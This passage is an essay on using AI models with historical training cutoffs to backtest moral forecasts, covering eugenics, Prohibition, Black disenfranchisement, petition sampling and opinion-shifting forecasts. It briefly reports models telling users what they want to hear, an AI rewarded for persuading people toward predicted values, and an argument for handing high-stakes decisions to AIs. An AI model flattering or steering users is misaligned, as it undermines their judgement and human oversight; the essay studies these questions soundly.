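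Convergence would be more informative. When two societies wander independently, the expected squared gap between them grows by 2σ² per decade on each value. In the arc of history theory, the gap should shrink, because the correct value acts as what Schwitzgebel calls a magnetic value. A simple way to write this is:

expected next value = current value + λ × (*m* − current value)

Here *m* is the magnetic value and λ is the strength of its pull. If λ is 0.05 per decade and *m* is +0.8, a culture that starts at −0.6 moves 0.07 in the first decade and covers half the distance to *m* in about 135 years.

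Hanson isn't convinced that values have converged. The world's average opinion may have changed a great deal while the differences between societies stayed as large as they were thousands of years ago. Even if researchers found convergence, they would have to rule out imitation and shared economic growth as causes, and few societies in the last century have been isolated enough to test this. A value that attracts people across societies also isn't necessarily correct, just as sugar appeals to people almost everywhere without being good for them.

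Periods of falling income offer the best chance to distinguish Huemer's explanation from Hanson's. Germany became much poorer after 1929 and much less liberal after 1933, which fits Hanson's view. But this is only one case, and the shift had many other causes, including a lost war. A proper test would need to compare many economic collapses.

Asking whether people endorse a change once they understand both sides comes closest to measuring improvement. A commenter on *Value evolution* suggests that a time traveller from today would be horrified by Roman slavery and gladiators, while a Roman visiting today would only be surprised that people can keep order and feed themselves without slaves and cruel punishments. If so, the Roman accepted cruelty mainly as a necessity. Another commenter replies that a visitor from the past would also be horrified, by interracial marriage and by women in authority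 over men. This difference in reactions is plausible for torture, but much less so for sex, religion and the family.

Some people have lived under both the old norms and the new ones. Cofnas quotes a man from the Auyana people of New Guinea who said life was better after the colonial government suppressed warfare, because he could leave his house in the morning without fear of being shot. Testimony like this is better evidence than the opinions of people who know only one system, although a collection of it would need to include people who preferred the old one.

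Vintage models allow a rough version of the same test. An examiner could show a model with an 1850 cutoff the later case for women's suffrage, show a modern model the best Victorian case against it, and compare how much each model changes its verdict. The comparison would be imperfect because the modern model has probably already read the Victorian case and the replies to it.

### Theories that don't start from the present

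Several philosophers try to define or explain progress without assuming that present values are the goal. Philip Kitcher, in *The Ethical Project* (2011), treats morality as a social technology that people invented to deal with failures of altruism, in which indifference to what others want leads to conflict. A change counts as progress if it solves such a problem. Similarly, a new drug is an improvement if it treats a disease, and we can see that without defining perfect health.

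This suits a backtest because the problem appears in texts from before the cutoff. For Mary Smith's petition of 1832, the label could record whether a later reform resolved her complaint about taxation and whether it created worse ones. But slaveholders complained about abolition, so the examiner also needs a rule for whose complaints count. Kitcher would settle this through a discussion among everyone affected, all of them well informed and sympathetic to one another, but no historical archive contains the results of such a discussion.

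Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell focus on the extension of moral concern to outsiders. As Cofnas summarises their theory, people restrict their concern to their own group when outsiders seem likely to bring disease, attack or compete for scarce resources, and extend it when life is safe and prosperous. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Buchanan and Powell also count other changes as progress, such as dropping groundless prohibitions, and don't claim to know the final moral truth.

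Under this theory, the label partly measures how safe a society felt. The label would be more trustworthy where the earlier view depended on a factual mistake, such as the belief that a minority spread disease, because a researcher can check the mistake without relying on present moral opinion. Cofnas objects that the theory can't explain every case, since men did not subordinate women out of fear that women would infect or attack them.

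In *Moral Teleology* (2023), Sauer argues that societies tend to improve even though there are no mind-independent moral facts and no final state they are heading for. Each generation passes on only some of its norms, and Sauer thinks this selection favours better ones. Growing societies admit more people to the benefits of cooperation, science discredits supposed differences between groups, and people who try new ways of living show that old restrictions were unnecessary. Institutions then preserve the gains. Sauer also denies that the convergence Huemer wants to explain happened, because he thinks cultures have shared their basic values all along.

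If Sauer is right, an examiner should prefer norms that have lasted for generations in laws and institutions over majority opinion at a single date. But lasting can't be enough, since slavery lasted for thousands of years. Sauer also has to say which surviving norms are improvements, and his examples, such as less discrimination and more equal participation, are ones most of his readers already favour. What counts as progress therefore still depends partly on present values.

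### What the label is worth without moral facts

Some anti-realists, who deny that there are moral truths independent of people's attitudes, accept this. For them, to call a change "progress" is to endorse it. On this view, the delayed label measures closeness to the values of whoever chose the label. That could be useful to a company that wants a chatbot to suit American users in 2026, but the company could get the same information more cheaply from a survey.

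History would add something only if the developer wanted the model to learn *how* people revise their values, as well as which values they reached. Carlsmith suspects that the way humans extend their ethical concepts to new cases may be specific to humans, and that teaching it to an AI may be more like raising someone in a culture than teaching mathematics. Past moral changes could supply examples of this reasoning, even if their outcomes weren't evidence of progress.

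Carlsmith is more doubtful about using the outcomes themselves. Researchers can't yet check a forecast about 2035, but they can grade shorter-term forecasts, or older ones whose dates have passed, and learn which methods work. Ethics offers no such feedback, because the historical record shows how moral thinking changed and where people came to agree, but not whether they were right. He writes that these points of consensus "feel much less like 'ground truth'".

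Someone who is undecided between these theories can still estimate what the label is worth. Suppose she gives a 50% chance to moral learning, in which the right side wins 80% of disputes, and a 50% chance to drift, in which it wins half of them (all invented). If she knows nothing else about a dispute, the probability that the winning side was right is

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65

A model that predicted every outcome perfectly would then be right about ethics 65% of the time, and more training on the same labels would not raise that figure. Most people are far more than 65% sure that abolition was right. Their confidence comes from what slavery did to the enslaved, and the case against slavery would be just as strong if the slaveholders had won.

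## Which past causes belong in the test?

An examiner who lists past moral changes already knows how each dispute ended, and most of the examples that come to mind are ones the reformers won. PROGRESS's *The Enemy of the Good*, the website of a European research project on moral progress, opens with foot binding, American slavery, votes for men only and laws against homosexuality. These are good examples of moral change, but they make a poor test because a model could get every answer right by always siding with the reformers.

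Suppose one model sides with the reformers in every dispute, while another picks the eventual winner 80% of the time (an invented figure), whether or not the reformers won. On a test of ten successful causes, the first model gets ten right and the second about eight. On a test of five successful and five failed causes, the first gets five right and the second still gets about eight. A test made only of successful causes therefore ranks the first model higher, even though it is worse at telling which causes succeeded.

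Siding with reformers is also different from the "always more liberal" rule. Many American reformers of 1910 wanted to sterilise people they considered unfit and to ban alcohol, and most people would now call both policies illiberal. An examiner who decides today which side of an old dispute was liberal is using hindsight.

### Causes that reformers backed and later opinion rejected

Eugenics aimed to improve human heredity by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. Pennsylvania's governor vetoed a compulsory sterilisation bill in 1905, Indiana passed the first such law in 1907, and American states eventually sterilised more than 60,000 people. A model with a 1905 cutoff could therefore answer questions about compulsory sterilisation, which legislators were already debating.

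Educated opinion would have been a bad guide on eugenics. Hansen (2018), reviewing Thomas C. Leonard's *Illiberal Reformers*, a book on Progressive Era economists, agrees with Leonard that eugenics was accepted science at the time. Law & Liberty's *Eugenics, American Progressivism, and the 'German Idea of the State'* quotes the historian Rudolph Vecoli, who concluded that reform groups and Progressive leaders promoted Wisconsin's sterilisation law.

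It is less clear how far this was true elsewhere. *Republicans, Democrats, Doctors* identifies the legislators who introduced each state's law and finds that party and "Progressive" labels explain little about who they were. Critics have also accused Leonard of quoting progressives selectively, though Magness defends him in *The Progressive Legacy Rolls On*. The test needs only the weaker claim that many educated reformers supported eugenics, which is not in doubt.

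The opposing view was in print too. *Eugenics No Joke* (1914), an item in a medical journal, answers a California sociologist who had called eugenics a joke. It concedes publicity seekers had made the subject ridiculous but insists a serious science lay underneath. A model that gave greater weight to the more measured and expert-sounding text would have favored the eugenicists' position.

Prohibition had even broader support. Congress proposed a constitutional ban on alcoholic drinks in 1917, and 46 of the 48 states ratified it. The ban took effect in January 1920, seven months before the amendment that gave American women the vote. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union had campaigned for both. Americans repealed Prohibition in December 1933 and kept women's suffrage, so a model trained to adopt the group's positions would have been right about suffrage but wrong about Prohibition.

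As the philosopher Appiah points out in *What Will Future Generations Condemn Us For?*, people often can't tell at the time whether a movement will turn out like abolition or like Prohibition. He suggests three signs that later generations will condemn a practice: people have already heard the arguments against it, its defenders appeal to tradition, human nature or necessity instead of morality, and its supporters avoid learning unpleasant facts about it. But the liquor trade of 1910 arguably showed all three. Temperance campaigners had argued their case for almost a century, drinkers could appeal to custom, and few of them wanted to think about the families drink had ruined.

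Failed causes are useful because people tend to see a successful policy as inevitable, or to support it because it succeeded. In *If EAs existed 100 years ago, would they support Prohibition?*, a discussion among effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), one contributor gives this as their reason for choosing Prohibition, which failed.

### A right won, lost and won again

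Other moral changes succeed and are then undone. After the Civil War, Black men in the American South gained the vote. In the decade after Mississippi rejoined the Union in 1870, it sent two Black senators to Washington, according to the Constitutional Rights Foundation's *Race and Voting*. An observer in 1875 might have thought this gain would last.

Southern governments then used poll taxes, literacy tests and other devices to keep Black citizens from voting, on top of years of violence. Louisiana had 130,334 registered Black voters in 1896 and 5,320 in 1900, a fall of 96%, according to *James Lee Dickey*, a study of a Black leader in Texas. Most of the South did not restore the right until Congress passed the Voting Rights Act of 1965. In Mississippi, 6.7% of eligible Black citizens were registered to vote in March 1965 and 59.8% in September 1967, according to the Economic Policy Institute's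 *Black voter registration in selected southern states*.

If a model with an 1875 cutoff predicted that Black people in Louisiana would keep voting, the prediction would be wrong with a label date of 1900 or 1950 but right with a label date of 1970. Including this case would penalise a model that assumes moral gains are permanent.

Louisiana's disenfranchisement of Black voters shows a problem with using law as a proxy for consensus. In 1900 nearly half of the state's people were Black, and they had not come to believe they should lose the vote. The new voting rules removed most of them from the electorate, so later elections and laws no longer reflected their opinion. An examiner who takes the label from state law adopts the view of the people who excluded them.

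### How the answer changes with the date and the society

The table gives labels for a model with a 1905 cutoff, taken from law and official practice.

| Question | Society | Label in 1930 | Label in 1950 | Label in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should the state sterilise people it considers unfit, without their consent? | United States | Yes | Yes | No |
| | Britain | No | No | No |
| Should the law ban the sale of alcoholic drinks? | United States | Yes | No | No |
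| | Britain | No | No | No |
| Should Black citizens vote on the same terms as white citizens? | Louisiana | No | No | Yes |
| Should women vote on the same terms as men? | United States | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| | Switzerland | No | No | Yes |

Of the four American questions (counting Louisiana's), only the one about women has the same label on all three dates. A model that gave the 2000 answers to all four would match one label from 1930, two from 1950 and all four from 2000.

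Even these labels leave out disagreement. Only about half the American states had sterilisation laws in 1930, so the "yes" relies heavily on the Supreme Court's approval of them. In the same year, only about three in ten respondents to a mass postal poll by the magazine *Literary Digest* wanted to keep enforcing Prohibition as it stood. The respondents were not a representative sample, but the result suggests that the law already lacked majority support.

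The wording of a question can also depend on hindsight. *The problem with reproductive freedom* reports that everyone in the present debate condemns forced sterilisation, but that scholars disagree about what else was wrong with eugenics. *Can 'eugenics' be defended?* notes that some philosophers still defend non-coercive versions. "Should the state sterilise people without their consent?" therefore has a clear label today, but "Should society try to improve the heredity of the next generation?" does not. In 1905 many people would have treated these as parts of one proposal, so an examiner who asks only the first question is using hindsight to choose the part that was later condemned.

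Using the words of an actual bill reduces this problem. The title of Indiana's 1907 law referred to preventing "procreation of confirmed criminals, idiots, imbeciles and rapists". That wording favours its supporters, so the examiner should also ask the question in the words of the law's opponents and report both answers.

### Were these mistakes moral or factual?

Someone could object that eugenics doesn't belong in a moral test because its supporters were mainly wrong about biology, and the case for sterilisation collapsed once scientists understood heredity better, without any change in values. Buchanan, in *Institutions, Beliefs and Ethics*, blames both bad empirical work and a misunderstanding of rights, according to a summary by one of his critics.

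Removing purely factual questions is easy. *Time Machine Experiments* rejected an old survey question about whether smoking causes lung cancer, because changes in the answers would reflect medical knowledge instead of moral opinion. Sterilisation is harder to handle because one question combines factual and moral claims.

A test can separate them by asking a model to suppose first that the factual claim is true, and then that it is false. For a model with a 1914 cutoff, the claim might be that "feeble-minded" parents nearly always have feeble-minded children. The examiner asks people today the same two questions. The table shows **invented** probabilities of approving compulsory sterilisation.

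| | If the claim about heredity is true | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Model with a 1914 cutoff | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| People in 2026 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The 1914 model's approval of the claim is 0.75 and that of people today is 0.02, so the gap to explain is 0.73. If the examiner corrects the model's facts first, approval falls by 0.60, which leaves 0.13 for values. If the examiner changes the values first, values account for 0.70 and facts for only 0.03. Both calculations are correct, so how much of the mistake counts as factual depends on which is changed first.

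The second calculation seems more important for someone who wants moral advice from the model. The model would drop its support for sterilisation if someone corrected its biology, but most people today would oppose the practice even if the biology were right. A model that needs only a plausible scientific claim to approve of coercion could make the same kind of mistake with a different claim.

Believing a convenient falsehood may itself be a moral fault. In *Knowing What Justice Means and Being Committed to It*, Forst (2021) responds to Buchanan's argument that people can firmly grasp the principles of justice and still oppose just reforms because of false factual beliefs. Forst asks how firm that grasp can be if they can't see actual injustice. An examiner could test a model for this fault by giving it equally weak evidence that poor families pass on vices and that rich families do, then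 checking whether it accepts the claim about the poor more readily.

Prohibition does not fit the factual explanation well either. American Heritage's *Reflections Dry Season* reports that deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking can cause, fell from 14.8 per 100,000 Americans in 1907 to 7.1 in 1920 and stayed below 7.6 throughout the 1920s. Most of the fall came before the national ban could have had much effect, though many states had already banned alcohol. We therefore can't conclude from these figures that Prohibition worked, but they give little reason to think its supporters were wrong about the harm of drink.

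Many opponents of Prohibition agreed with its supporters that heavy drinking was harmful. One critic in Teaching American History's *Prohibition Success or Failure*, writing after five years of the ban, accepts that intemperance is an evil but denies that coercion can cure it. So a test should include separate questions on whether heavy drinking is wrong, whether a ban would reduce it, and whether the state may impose one. Repeal reversed the American answer only to the last question, partly because the ban had reduced drinking less than people had hoped.

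The factual explanation works even less well for Black voting rights. New evidence explains neither why white Louisianans took away the vote nor why Congress restored it.

### Causes without a settled answer

In 1880 about 80,000 people petitioned Parliament against vivisection (experiments on living animals). British law still allows such experiments under licence, and people still disagree about whether they are wrong. An examiner therefore has no settled answer to use when grading a model with an 1880 training cutoff on this question.

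Keeping only settled issues would bring back the bias towards victories, because it would exclude many causes that haven't won. Those causes can remain open indefinitely, whereas a victory has a date, such as the passing of a law.

Giving forecast questions a fixed date solves this problem. "Will British law forbid experiments on living animals by the end of 1980?" has a clear answer, which is no. But the examiner can only publish the model's answer to the moral question and leave it unscored. Appiah expects future generations to condemn industrial meat production, according to The Spokesman-Review, but his prediction can't serve as a label for their judgment.

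First Things' *Moral Blind Spots* offers a way to settle more cases. It argues that support for Prohibition faded while horror at slavery grew because slavery denied the human value of a particular group. The same principle fits forced sterilisation and the loss of Black voting rights. But the essay applies the principle to cases whose outcomes are already known, and the principle can't settle disputes about who has that value, such as those over animals and embryos.

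Some disagreements between societies may never end. More than 60 countries still have laws against sex between men, while many others recognise same-sex marriage. The examiner can ask a model to forecast what share of countries will permit same-sex relationships at a given date, then score the difference between the predicted and actual shares. To score the model's view of whether these relationships are wrong, the examiner still has to choose which society's view to use as the correct answer.

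### Choosing the issues by a fixed rule

The best way to avoid favoring causes that later won is to draw the issues from a list made before anyone knew the results. Petitions to the House of Commons are a good source. The House received more than a million between 1780 and 1918, on over 33,000 issues (Miller, 2024, *A Nation of Petitioners*). From 1833 a parliamentary committee recorded each petition's subject and number of signatures. History Workshop's *Petition, Petition, Petition* notes that conservative and reactionary campaigners, as well as reformers, used petitions, so the records include many causes that nobody now celebrates.

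An examiner could choose a year at random, combine petitions for and against the same proposal, rank the proposals by total signatures, and take the top 40. That is slightly more than the number needed to detect 70% accuracy if the proposals are independent. The wording would come from the petitions.

Using petitions to choose the causes for 1880 would give an unfamiliar picture of Victorian morality. Huzzey and Miller (2020), in *Petitions, Parliament and Political Culture*, counted 1.5 million signatures that year on more than 250 issues. Over 580,000 of them, nearly 40%, were on petitions against Sunday alcohol sales. Wales closed its pubs on Sundays in 1881, and its last "dry" district voted to open them in 1996, while England never adopted a general ban. Few people today would list Sunday drinking among the great moral questions, which is a good reason to rely on petitions rather than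 present-day judgment.

The choice of year can still distort the sample. In 1843 two campaigns, against the corn laws and against the education clauses of a factory bill, produced 89% of all petitions. Between 1869 and 1872, supporters of a bill to let local areas ban alcohol sent 15,808 petitions, but in 1873 they sent only 35, because the main temperance organisation had decided to pause petitioning. Combining several years would help, but the issues would still not be independent, since petitions about drink make up nearly 30% of all petitions after 1833.

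Ranking issues by signatures favours well-organised campaigns, but drawing them at random would mostly produce obscure ones. Huzzey and Miller found that 84% of issues attracted ten petitions or fewer. Someone also has to decide which issues count as moral. The examiner could ask several people to judge this from the petitions alone, though they would probably remember how the famous causes turned out.

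A fixed rule can't include a cause that nobody could safely or effectively promote. Few people in 1880 would have signed a petition to legalise sex between men. Colonial subjects had a formal right to petition Parliament but found it much harder to use in practice. Huzzey and Miller found only one colonial question that attracted mass support after the 1830s, an 1890 proposal to add Indian representatives to India's governing councils. A sample of petitions would therefore contain little about whether Britain should rule India at all.

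Petitions are also much less useful for the twentieth century, because their numbers collapsed during the First World War (PSA Parliaments, *What does petitioning in the 20th century show us*, 2022). Motions and bills from individual members of Parliament could replace them, but only for causes that had a supporter in the House.

### Fixing the questions and reporting several dates

Before running the model, the examiner should publish the questions, the label dates and the evidence that will determine each label. This prevents anyone from choosing a convenient label date after seeing the scores, but it doesn't remove the hindsight of the person who wrote the questions.

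*Time Machine Experiments* shows that a preregistered study, one whose design is recorded in advance, can still select its questions by outcome. The researchers ranked one set of candidate questions by how far American opinion had moved between the first and latest surveys, and carried forward those with the largest changes. This suited their purpose of showing people a contrast with the past, but in a backtest it would guarantee a poor score for the "nothing changes" rule.

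Paleka and colleagues describe how some researchers have partly remedied this by writing, for each question, a similar one with the opposite answer. Even then, questions written from later reports tend to be too specific. For example, a question about a constitutional ban on liquor "for beverage purposes" would reveal that its author had read the 1919 amendment. A vintage model could write the questions instead, since its training data shouldn't show which details would matter, but current vintage models may be too weak to write them well.

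The examiner should also report results for several label dates and societies separately, without averaging them. The table above has 12 labels for the four American questions across the three dates. A model that gave the American answers of 2000 and a model that backed every reform would each match seven. A model that gives one answer to each question can match at most nine, by supporting women's suffrage, opposing Prohibition, and approving of both forced sterilisation and the exclusion of Black voters.

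Reporting each date separately shows that the model with the answers of 2000 does badly in 1930 because American law then permitted forced sterilisation and Louisiana kept most Black citizens from voting. Which date to trust is still a moral judgement that users of the results have to make, because the label dates don't settle it.

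## Would success on past changes carry over to open questions?

Suppose a vintage model passes a test with all of these safeguards. It favours abolition and votes for women, opposes compulsory sterilisation, and could not have learned the outcomes from its training data. Whether to trust its answers to open questions depends on what it learned that let it pass.

### Three ways to pass

The model might have learned a trend, such as that moral concern keeps spreading to more groups. It might have learned to side with whoever is campaigning for change. Or it might weigh the arguments. All three approaches can give the right answer on slavery but different answers on whether scientists may use pigs in medical experiments, an example from Carlsmith.

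The trend in animal experiments depends on the starting year. In Britain, the number of scientific procedures on living animals fell from over 5 million a year in the early 1970s to under 3 million around 2000, rose above 4 million by 2015, and then fell again. Siding with reformers doesn't give a single answer either, because animal advocates campaign against the experiments while some patients' groups want faster progress on transplanting pig kidneys into people. A model that weighed the arguments would have to consider how much the pigs suffer, how much patients gain, and whether the same reasoning would permit experiments on humans with similar mental abilities.

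An examiner can tell these habits apart by changing one feature of the question at a time. The table shows **invented** probabilities that a model approves of the experiment.

| Version of the question | Follows the trend | Sides with reformers | Weighs arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painful experiment, small medical benefit | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Painless experiment, large medical benefit | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
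| Painful, small benefit, but campaigners want it and tradition forbids it | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Painful, small benefit, but public approval has risen for 30 years | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Researchers could run this check on any current model because it doesn't require knowing the right answers. A real model would probably show a mixture of the three habits. A small response to public approval isn't necessarily a fault, since other people's opinions can be evidence.

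Even a model that weighs arguments may have learned a principle that works only for humans. Condorcet based rights on the ability to reason and form moral ideas, while Bentham thought the capacity to suffer was what mattered. Both principles condemn slavery and can support votes for women, but only Bentham's gives pigs a strong claim to moral consideration. A model could therefore answer every historical question correctly using either principle, and its score would not show which one it had used.

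More past disputes about adult humans wouldn't help, because the two principles mostly agree on them. Questions about infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities would help a little, because later opinion gives both groups full protection, which counts against basing rights on reason alone. But those cases also fit the principle that all and only humans matter, which excludes pigs.

### Ability and disposition

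An AI capable of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection may still not be disposed to do it, which is Carlsmith's main worry. The capability might also come too late for the early systems that people rely on.

A historical test mainly measures capability. If a vintage model reached later views of slavery by good reasoning, that would show a model can learn such reasoning from the texts of the time. It would be weak evidence about the disposition of the systems people use, because they have different training data and post-training.

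To test disposition, an examiner needs tasks in which nobody raises a moral question. For example, the examiner could ask an AI to design the cheapest possible drug trial on pigs, and check whether it gives their suffering as much weight as it does when asked about the ethics directly. Carlsmith makes a similar point about training, and is especially interested in examples where someone has to extend a principle while dealing with a real case, rather than the theoretical arguments in most academic papers. Historical records contain such cases, including the Quaker meetings that had to decide whether members could own slaves.

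Carlsmith doubts there is a single correct way to extend existing moral practice in the case of pigs. People with the same values might refine them differently and reach different verdicts. If so, a developer who wants an AI to do "human-like" philosophy has to decide whose philosophy it should resemble, just as an examiner has to decide which society's later opinion to use as the label.

### Questioning present taboos

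One informal experiment tested whether models can question the morality of their own time. Its prompt described Kazimierz Łyszczyński, a Polish nobleman executed in 1689 for denying that God exists, and asked the model to identify a present-day taboo that might deserve similar questioning. The taboo had to be on discussing an idea, not on an action, and no large group could already be questioning it openly. These conditions ruled out easy answers such as polyamory or eating insects.

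The researcher ran the prompt ten times on each of five models, three from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, and classified each answer as a genuine taboo, a mistake or a repeat. The models often found genuine taboos, although their developers had trained them to avoid giving offence. GPT-4o did worst. An earlier version of the prompt led another model to claim it is taboo to say that a person can have a deeper relationship with another human than with a dog.

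This is weak evidence. The researcher alone judged the answers, partly by whether they would feel comfortable posting the forbidden opinion on Twitter, and published only the examples they thought least likely to start an argument. Ten runs per model are too few to rank them, because a model that succeeded in seven could have a true success rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%. Some answers may have come from lists of dangerous ideas in the training data. All five models are now old.

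Finding a taboo is also much easier than judging whether it is justified, since many taboos protect something worth protecting. These models also tend to tell users what they seem to want to hear, so a model that questions a taboo when asked may never do so unprompted.

A vintage model would allow a stricter version of the test. An examiner could ask a model with an 1850 cutoff to name the taboos of its time that most deserve questioning, then count how many later disappeared. In America in 1850, for example, it was taboo to say that there is nothing wrong with interracial relationships. This version would at least replace the researcher's sense of what is taboo with a historical record, though a taboo can disappear without anyone refuting it.

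### Selecting ways of reasoning

Bentham's Bulldog reported in 2026 on Shulman's plan to choose rules of reasoning by their success on checkable questions. The plan doesn't need moral labels. The rules could differ in how much weight they give to intuitions, whether they rely on intuitions about particular cases or about general principles, and how strongly they favor a simple theory over one that fits all the data.

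Under the plan Shulman described to 80,000 Hours in 2024, developers would write the rules in ordinary language. One rule might require the AI to check whether its answer would change if the interested parties swapped sides. Another might require it to state a hypothesis before looking at the data. The list has to be short, because a long enough list could contain the answers. To expose loopholes, developers would also try to train an AI to deceive them while obeying the rules. As a further check, an AI with only the data available in 1900 could try to predict quantum mechanics.

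The plan looks promising where a moral view rests on bad reasoning. Shulman's examples include the divine right of kings and the argument that women should be kept out of a profession because they don't want to enter it, which fails because there would then be no need to keep them out. The dispute about pigs also has factual parts, such as how much pigs suffer and how often results in pigs hold for humans.

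But two AIs could agree on all of those facts, reason equally well, and still disagree because one starts from the intuition that humans matter far more than pigs. Their scores in physics wouldn't show which starting point is right. Bentham's Bulldog replies that superintelligent AIs would probably be free of common human biases, such as neglecting the size of a problem because it is hard to picture, and suggests combining the views of several of the best AIs. That would help with errors of scale, which arithmetic can expose, but not much with the question of who counts, because AIs trained on the same human writing could all inherit the same mistake. Bentham's Bulldog gives about a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions.

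The starting intuitions may be unreliable. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) describes someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia and then learns that a pill caused the belief. The belief could still be true (one species is native there), but the person no longer has a reason to hold it. Proponents of evolutionary debunking argue that the same applies to moral intuitions, because natural selection favoured whatever helped people reproduce, whether or not it was morally true. One version of the argument challenges the preference for our own species. These arguments are very controversial, and the most ambitious ones would discredit every value, leaving an AI with no values to start from.

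In a conversation recorded in notes by Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation, Shulman suggested a less drastic approach of identifying the mental process behind an intuition, working out which intuitions it would have produced in other circumstances, and deciding whether to trust it. For example, many people feel it is worse to hurt a dog than a pig. If the same process would have made them feel the opposite in a society that kept pigs as pets and ate dogs, the feeling is poor evidence about either animal.

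Historical moral labels would strengthen Shulman's plan slightly, because they would be its only evidence about how the rules perform in ethics. Suppose one set of rules reaches the later view in 80% of moral disputes and another in 60% (both invented). An AI gets eight of ten independent issues right. That result is only

(0.8 ÷ 0.6)⁸ × (0.2 ÷ 0.4)² ≈ 2.5

times as probable under the better rules as under the worse ones, and real issues aren't independent. In mathematics, developers can compare the same rules on thousands of problems.

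Ten labels could still reveal a disastrous set of rules, such as one that gives very good results in physics but leads to a defence of slavery when applied to the texts of 1780. They would be more useful as a final check than as training data because there are so few. Relying on them heavily would also favour rules that reproduce present opinion, including any mistaken views people now hold about pigs.

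### Predicting values and adopting them

In *Axiological Futurism*, the philosopher John Danaher proposes a systematic study of how human values could change. He separates how they will change from how they should. Values can change in three ways: people add or drop things they care about, widen or narrow the circle of beings that matter, or rank their values differently. These changes can come from new ideas or new material conditions, and usually come from both.

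Danaher wants to map several possible futures and plan for them rather than predict which one will happen. Hopster replies that there are so many possible values that researchers need a way to narrow them to realistic ones. For example, people could realistically give pigs legal protection from slaughter, or farm far more of them for organs. Danaher notes that people usually come to see a wider moral circle as progress, but that nothing guarantees it will keep widening, since it narrowed under fascism.

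Someone who learns where values are heading could try to get there early or try to prevent the change. Danaher allows for both, and mentions American judges who have reasoned from a wish to be on the "right side of history". That wish makes sense only if the later view is more likely to be right. Suppose someone learned for certain that people in 2100 will reject eating pigs. The effect on their own opinion should be

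new odds that it is wrong = old odds × (chance of this rejection if it is wrong ÷ chance of it if it isn't)

If cheap cultivated meat would make people reject slaughter whether or not it is wrong, their rejection wouldn't be evidence about whether slaughter is wrong. But cheap substitutes could also make people's judgement more reliable, because they would no longer have a reason to excuse a practice they enjoyed. So a material cause doesn't by itself discredit the later view.

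A model's forecast of later opinion is weaker evidence than the opinion itself, because the forecast only summarises what is already known. If a published argument leads the model to predict that people will reject pig farming, a reader should assess that argument. Treating the forecast as a further reason would count the same evidence twice.

Developers also have to decide how far an AI should act on a moral view that it expects people to adopt. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues for handing most high-stakes decisions to AIs whose values change as they reflect. Dale and Saad think it is safer for an AI to revise its values too little than too much, because a bad revision could make a safe system dangerous, while people can correct a missed revision later. They propose a parliament of AIs with different outlooks that acts only when its members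 largely agree.

The cautious view seems right for AIs that control weapons or infrastructure. But it assumes that waiting does little harm, which Dale and Saad accept isn't always true. A parliament like this, formed in 1780 from the outlooks of the time, would probably have left slavery in place, and later correction would have come too late for the people who died enslaved. An AI could avoid the worst of both dangers by arguing openly for an unpopular moral view while leaving the decision to people.

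### Forecasts that change opinion

Arguing openly has its own difficulty once millions of people consult the same model, because telling them where morality is heading may help take it there. Suppose that 30% of a country's people think eating pigs is wrong, and that this share would otherwise stay the same. A popular model announces in 2026 that the share will reach *f* by 2050, and each year opinion moves a twentieth of the way towards the announced figure:

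next year's share = this year's share + 0.05 × (*f* − this year's share)

An announced forecast of 70% leads to a share of about 58% in 2050, and an announced forecast of 10% leads to about 16%. (The inputs to this calculation are invented.) Both forecasts get the direction right and beat the "nothing changes" baseline by a wide margin, even though nothing would have changed without the announcement.

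A backtest can't reveal this problem, because nobody in 1850 read the forecasts of a model with an 1850 cutoff. Accuracy on past changes also doesn't show that a model will be careful with its influence. A developer who kept rewarding a deployed model for accurate moral forecasts would also be rewarding it for persuading people. ProgressGym's PG-Coevolve task deliberately rewards an AI for moving simulated people towards the values of later centuries, but developers of a model in use today have no record of the next century's values to use as a target.

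Announcing a prediction can also change whether it comes true. Danaher gives the example of a predicted future without privacy. People who like the idea can use the prediction to argue for new laws, while people who hate it can organise to stop them. He replies that all study of the future faces this problem, and that considering several possible futures may make people less hasty in judging them. That is a reasonable defence of an academic article, but it is less reassuring for a chatbot that gives everyone the same answer, especially if it names one future instead of several.

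Forecasts that few people see are much safer to score, because they are less likely to influence the opinions they predict. Strimling and colleagues published predictions of American moral opinion up to 2030 in a scientific journal, and hardly any of the people who answer the surveys will have read them. A developer could similarly seal a model's forecasts until the label date, but nobody could use them as advice before then. The developer could instead show the forecasts only in randomly chosen regions and compare how opinion moves there and elsewhere. People talk to friends and relatives in other regions, so this comparison would probably understate the model's influence.
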